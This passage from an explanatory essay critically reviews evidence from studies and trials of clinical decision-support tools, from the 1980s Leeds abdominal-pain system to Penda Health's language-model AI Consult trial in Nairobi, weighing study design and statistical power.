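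The perforation figures are also based on few patients. The unit had 85 cases of appendicitis in the first 11 months, or nearly 25 a quarter. If each percentage came from one quarter, 36 and 4 per cent would mean about nine perforations in the first quarter and one in the last.

### 16,737 patients in eight hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger study, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight hospitals. It compared a baseline period of about a year, before doctors had the system, with a later period when they had it. One hospital had no usable baseline data.

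| Measure | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Decisions that put the patient at risk, such as delaying surgery for 24 hours | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Perforation among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The first three rows concern diagnoses and decisions, and the last two concern patients' health. All the changes except the fall in deaths were statistically significant. Fewer perforations benefit patients because a burst appendix can spread infection through the abdomen.

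A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that care was improving anyway, or that doctors tried harder because they knew researchers were watching. Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients and the rate at which they arrived were similar in both periods. Surgeons probably didn't lower the perforation rate merely by diagnosing appendicitis in many milder cases, because about 12 per cent of patients had an inflamed appendix before the system arrived and 13 per cent afterwards.

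Part of the rise in accuracy may come from the scoring. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14 to 2 per cent. If half of the extra diagnoses were correct, they would account for six of the 20 percentage points.

### How much the computer contributed

At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each part of the system. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. One used only the structured forms, and the others used the forms with the computer, with feedback on their performance, or with both. Forms alone raised the first doctor's accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent, and forms with the computer raised it to 64.8 per cent. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent.

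Adams and colleagues do not report assigning the doctors to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or enthusiasm. The "forms" figure also includes any effect of being studied, because it is measured against the period before the study began. They report similar trends for perforations and dangerous errors but do not give a separate figure for each group.

The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 68.2 per cent of the patients whose findings were entered, down from 91.8 per cent in 1971. Junior doctors could still gain from it, because their accuracy had started at about 46 per cent. Senior doctors had less to gain, because surgical teams were right for 74.2 per cent of patients once they had the test results.

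In his 1989 review, Sutton gave the computer much less credit. He accepted that patients had fared better where hospitals introduced it, though he considered it less accurate than clinicians. He attributed much of the improvement to the structured forms and some to the feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those. A program less accurate than doctors can still help them by catching mistakes they would otherwise miss, but only if they recognise when it is right, which is hard for inexperienced doctors.

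The 1986 figures support Sutton on the importance of the forms, but they also suggest that the computer added something. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) covered 12,506 patients at a London hospital and a Yorkshire one. Doctors who used forms and the computer performed better than those who used forms alone. Doctors who used forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who received live advice from the computer. The computer's contribution may therefore have come largely from training inexperienced doctors, which a hospital could do away from patients.

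The study compared groups of doctors in different periods, so it shares some of the earlier study's weaknesses. De Dombal also had a stake in the result because he led the group that created the program.

Forms have not improved diagnosis everywhere. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) describes a hospital in Mora, Sweden, that introduced a structured schedule for examining patients with abdominal pain. The preliminary diagnosis was right for 58 per cent of 790 patients in 1996, before the schedule, and for 54 per cent of 3,073 patients between 1997 and 2000. This was another before-and-after comparison, so the small fall may have had other causes. But it is evidence against expecting every hospital to gain 11 points from a form. In the British studies, doctors also had an enthusiastic project leader and, in several hospitals,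 a research assistant who followed up cases and reported the results to them.

That support may also have helped keep the system in use. In 1987, seven health districts in north-west England introduced computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain on a trial basis. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that only two still used it routinely after 12 months, despite its good reputation elsewhere.

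The Leeds package probably improved care in the hospitals that took part in 1986. The forms and the extra attention seem to have produced somewhat more than half of the gain in junior doctors' accuracy, and the computer most of the rest. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the fall in perforations.

### QMR and Iliad in the laboratory

Laboratory studies give testers more control, since every doctor can receive the same cases. These studies can measure changes in diagnosis but not in patients' health, because the doctors assess written cases instead of treating patients.

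*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) reports a study of 216 people at three US academic medical centres, split equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students. The researchers gave each participant nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Participants listed possible diagnoses for each case before and after consulting QMR or Iliad.

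The correct diagnosis was on 39.5 per cent of the lists before the consultation and 45.4 per cent afterwards. The net gain of about six percentage points hides changes in both directions:

- In 232 consultations (12 per cent), the participant added the correct diagnosis.
- In 117 consultations (6 per cent), the participant had listed the correct diagnosis but dropped it after using the program.

For every two correct diagnoses that participants gained, they lost one.

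Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list, and the average score rose from 5.7 to 6.1. Researchers often express the size of such a change as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect here was 0.32 overall, 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad, although Iliad covered more diseases (920, against QMR's 623). Students improved more than residents and faculty.

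Participants always worked without the program first, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time. But that can't easily explain why QMR's effect was more than twice as large as Iliad's, since users of both programs had a second chance to think. At least some of the benefit probably came from the software.

The quality of a program's suggestions in each case also matters. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) had 108 US physicians (67 internists, 35 family physicians and six others) use QMR on written cases, and 107 returned usable answers. The study used three sets of eight cases, which differed in difficulty and in how well QMR could handle them.

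Physicians did significantly better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could supply better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions. This suggests they could pick out useful advice, as Berner had hoped when her team recommended such programs in 1994. However, no group worked without QMR, so the study can't show how many of the diagnoses the physicians would have reached by themselves. Some cases may be easy for both QMR and physicians, for instance because the patient has one highly characteristic finding.

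The program did not usually mislead people in either study. The overreliance experiments, which deliberately gave wrong advice, show how such advice can mislead people. A realistic test needs both right and wrong advice in the proportions that users will meet.

### A randomised trial of case-based self-care

selfBACK, the phone app for people with low back pain, is a rare case-based system with a large randomised trial. It gives patients advice on looking after themselves and does not diagnose anything, so its results say little about diagnostic programs. They do show how to test a case-based product on patients' health.

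*Effectiveness of App-Delivered, Tailored Self-management Support* (Sandal, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes how the app works. A new user fills in a questionnaire, and the system finds the most similar earlier user whose plan succeeded. It adapts that plan into a weekly programme of walking, exercises and short educational messages. At the end of the week, the user answers questions about pain, confidence and obstacles, and a wristband reports their step count. The system searches again with the updated profile and produces the next week's plan.

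Some of the plan comes from earlier cases, but the step goal comes from a formula. Sandal and colleagues calculate the goal as the average of last week's goal and the steps the user took. Someone who had a goal of 6,000 steps a day and managed 4,000 would get a new goal of 5,000, which they could then adjust by up to 10 per cent.

The trial enrolled 461 adults in Denmark and Norway in 2019. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care or usual care plus the app. The main outcome was a disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, on which participants averaged 10.4 at the start. After three months, the app group scored 0.79 points better than the usual-care group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.51). Earlier estimates of the smallest improvement that matters to a patient range from 2 to 4 points, and the researchers described the benefit as small and "of uncertain clinical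 significance".

In the same trial, 52 per cent of the app group improved by at least 4 points, compared with 39 per cent of the usual-care group. This is consistent with the small difference in averages, because a small shift in the average can move many people past a threshold. But the gap depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 2 points, the figures were 68 and 60 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. After nine months, they were 65 and 63 per cent.

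Among app users who created at least six weekly plans in the first 12 weeks, the advantage over usual care was 0.61 points and no longer statistically significant. One would expect a larger benefit among people who used the app more, although regular users may differ from others in ways that affect their recovery.

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own disability, so those with the app may have rated themselves more generously. The app group also received exercise videos, a wristband, encouraging messages and a meeting with a research assistant, none of which were part of usual care. The trial therefore tested the whole package, and the case-based search might have contributed nothing. A more specific test would give a control group the same app with plans taken from randomly chosen earlier users.

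A 2023 trial of the app had a stronger comparison. OrthoEvidence's *AI-Based Self-Management App for Treating Neck and Back Pain* reports that 294 patients with neck or back pain received usual care alone, usual care plus the app, or usual care plus a self-help website. The app did not improve musculoskeletal health significantly more than either alternative. These patients had been referred to specialists, so their problems may have been harder to treat, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Still, the two trials provide no evidence that matching patients with similar earlier cases works better than giving everyone good general advice.

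### Case-based insulin doses

Insulin dosing suits case-based reasoning better than most medical tasks because the outcome is known within hours. People with type 1 diabetes often use a bolus calculator, which works out the insulin for a meal from its carbohydrate content and the current blood glucose. ABC4D, a smartphone bolus calculator, adds a case base of earlier meals and follows the full cycle of retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. It finds a similar situation, uses the settings stored with it, and corrects them for the next time if glucose then rises too high or falls too low.

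*Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes two early tests. In the first, a one-month simulation with 20 virtual patients, the full method controlled glucose significantly better than a method that made the same kind of corrections without a case base. Unlike the selfBACK trials, this comparison isolates the contribution of the cases, but the simulation leaves out any missed doses or misjudged meals that its designers didn't foresee. In the second test, 10 adults used ABC4D for six weeks and had fewer episodes of low glucose after meals. The study had no random assignment, and people often manage their diabetes more carefully while taking part in research.

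Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven of them, including trials of ABC4D and of PEPPER, another case-based dosing system. With PEPPER, participants' glucose was in the recommended range 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58.4 per cent in the control condition. The difference, about an hour a day, was not statistically significant. The review found no increase in severe low glucose or other serious harm with any of the seven systems. Its main examples of improved glucose control are closed-loop pumps, which deliver insulin automatically, and a conversational program that helps people adjust their doses.

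One trial in the review instead tested whether a machine-learning program in Chinese hospitals was about as good as senior endocrinologists at setting insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients' glucose was in range 76.4 per cent of the time with the program and 73.6 per cent with the specialists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Physicians accepted 98.9 per cent of the program's recommendations. A result like this gives no health reason to replace good care, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital without an endocrinologist.

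### Language models in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat patients on their own. OpenAI worked with Penda to study AI Consult, a tool that Penda built on OpenAI's language models. As the officer fills in the record, the model checks it and displays green for no problem, yellow for a minor problem or red for a critical one. The officer can read the advice and use or ignore it. AI Consult does much the same job as QMR's critique of a doctor's diagnosis, but the officer doesn't have to request it.

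Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. According to Devex, a development news outlet, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in 25 of 100 visits, those with it would make them in 21. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers came mostly from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

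Three of the Penda researchers then worked with outside researchers on a randomised trial that measured an outcome more important to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to decided which events counted as treatment failure.

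The table separates what officers did from what happened to their patients.

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | | |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 42% | 46% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Referral of eligible children to a nutritionist | 34% | 29% |
| **Health** | | |
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% |
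| Admission to hospital or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The tool did improve the records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. For the treatment plan, the odds were 1.71 times as high. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that care improved as well as the notes. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better written plan does not prove that the patient received better treatment. The unchanged decisions about antibiotics and blood pressure also give reason to doubt that care improved, although some of those comparisons involved few patients.

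### Why the trial could not settle the question

The main analysis leaned in favour of AI Consult, although the raw treatment failure rates seem to favour working without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the first clinic, whoever provides it, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is.

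Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was too small to confirm a benefit of that size, because the team had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent. A common approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p)/d²

where p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. To detect a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, each group needs 16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825/0.005², or about 11,000 patients. Because patients of the same officer tend to fare alike, the team had allowed for 1.5 times as many as a simple formula requires. The same allowance here gives about 16,500 in each group, or 33,000 in all. The trial analysed 9,347.

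Officers also did not follow much of the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 visits with a red alert and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these visits, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4 per cent. Better uptake might have produced a larger benefit, but the reviewers rated 4 per cent of the advice as at least somewhat unsafe, so requiring officers to follow every red alert would cause some harm.

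Several other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and may have exchanged ideas. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so AI Consult had less to add than it might in a clinic without such checks. About 98 per cent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The trial also used an old model, GPT-4o, and a current one would probably give better advice.

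In July 2026, Michigan Public reported a case that shows what a two-week follow-up can miss. A few months earlier, a Penda clinical officer named Njeri had heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child, whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started medication. Had the defect been missed, it might not have caused noticeable trouble within 14 days. One good outcome doesn't show how often the tool helps, because patients for whom it made no difference aren't interviewed. But a few such children could easily go unnoticed in an average over 9,000 mostly mild illnesses.

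The cost figures look favourable. Using the model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with AI Consult. But the team ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the four cents don't include building the tool, connecting it to the records or maintaining it. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

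Agweyu and colleagues leave open what the main outcome should be for a tool that covers all of primary care. Hospital admissions and deaths are so rare there that detecting a modest change would take more than 100,000 patients. One solution is to study a condition where a wrong decision soon causes measurable harm, as the Leeds group did with appendicitis. For patients like the woman with the swollen calf, a hospital could randomise its emergency doctors and measure the time from arrival to the first dose of anticoagulant. This still measures what doctors do, but for a patient with a clot in the lung it is tied much more closely to survival than the quality of a note is.
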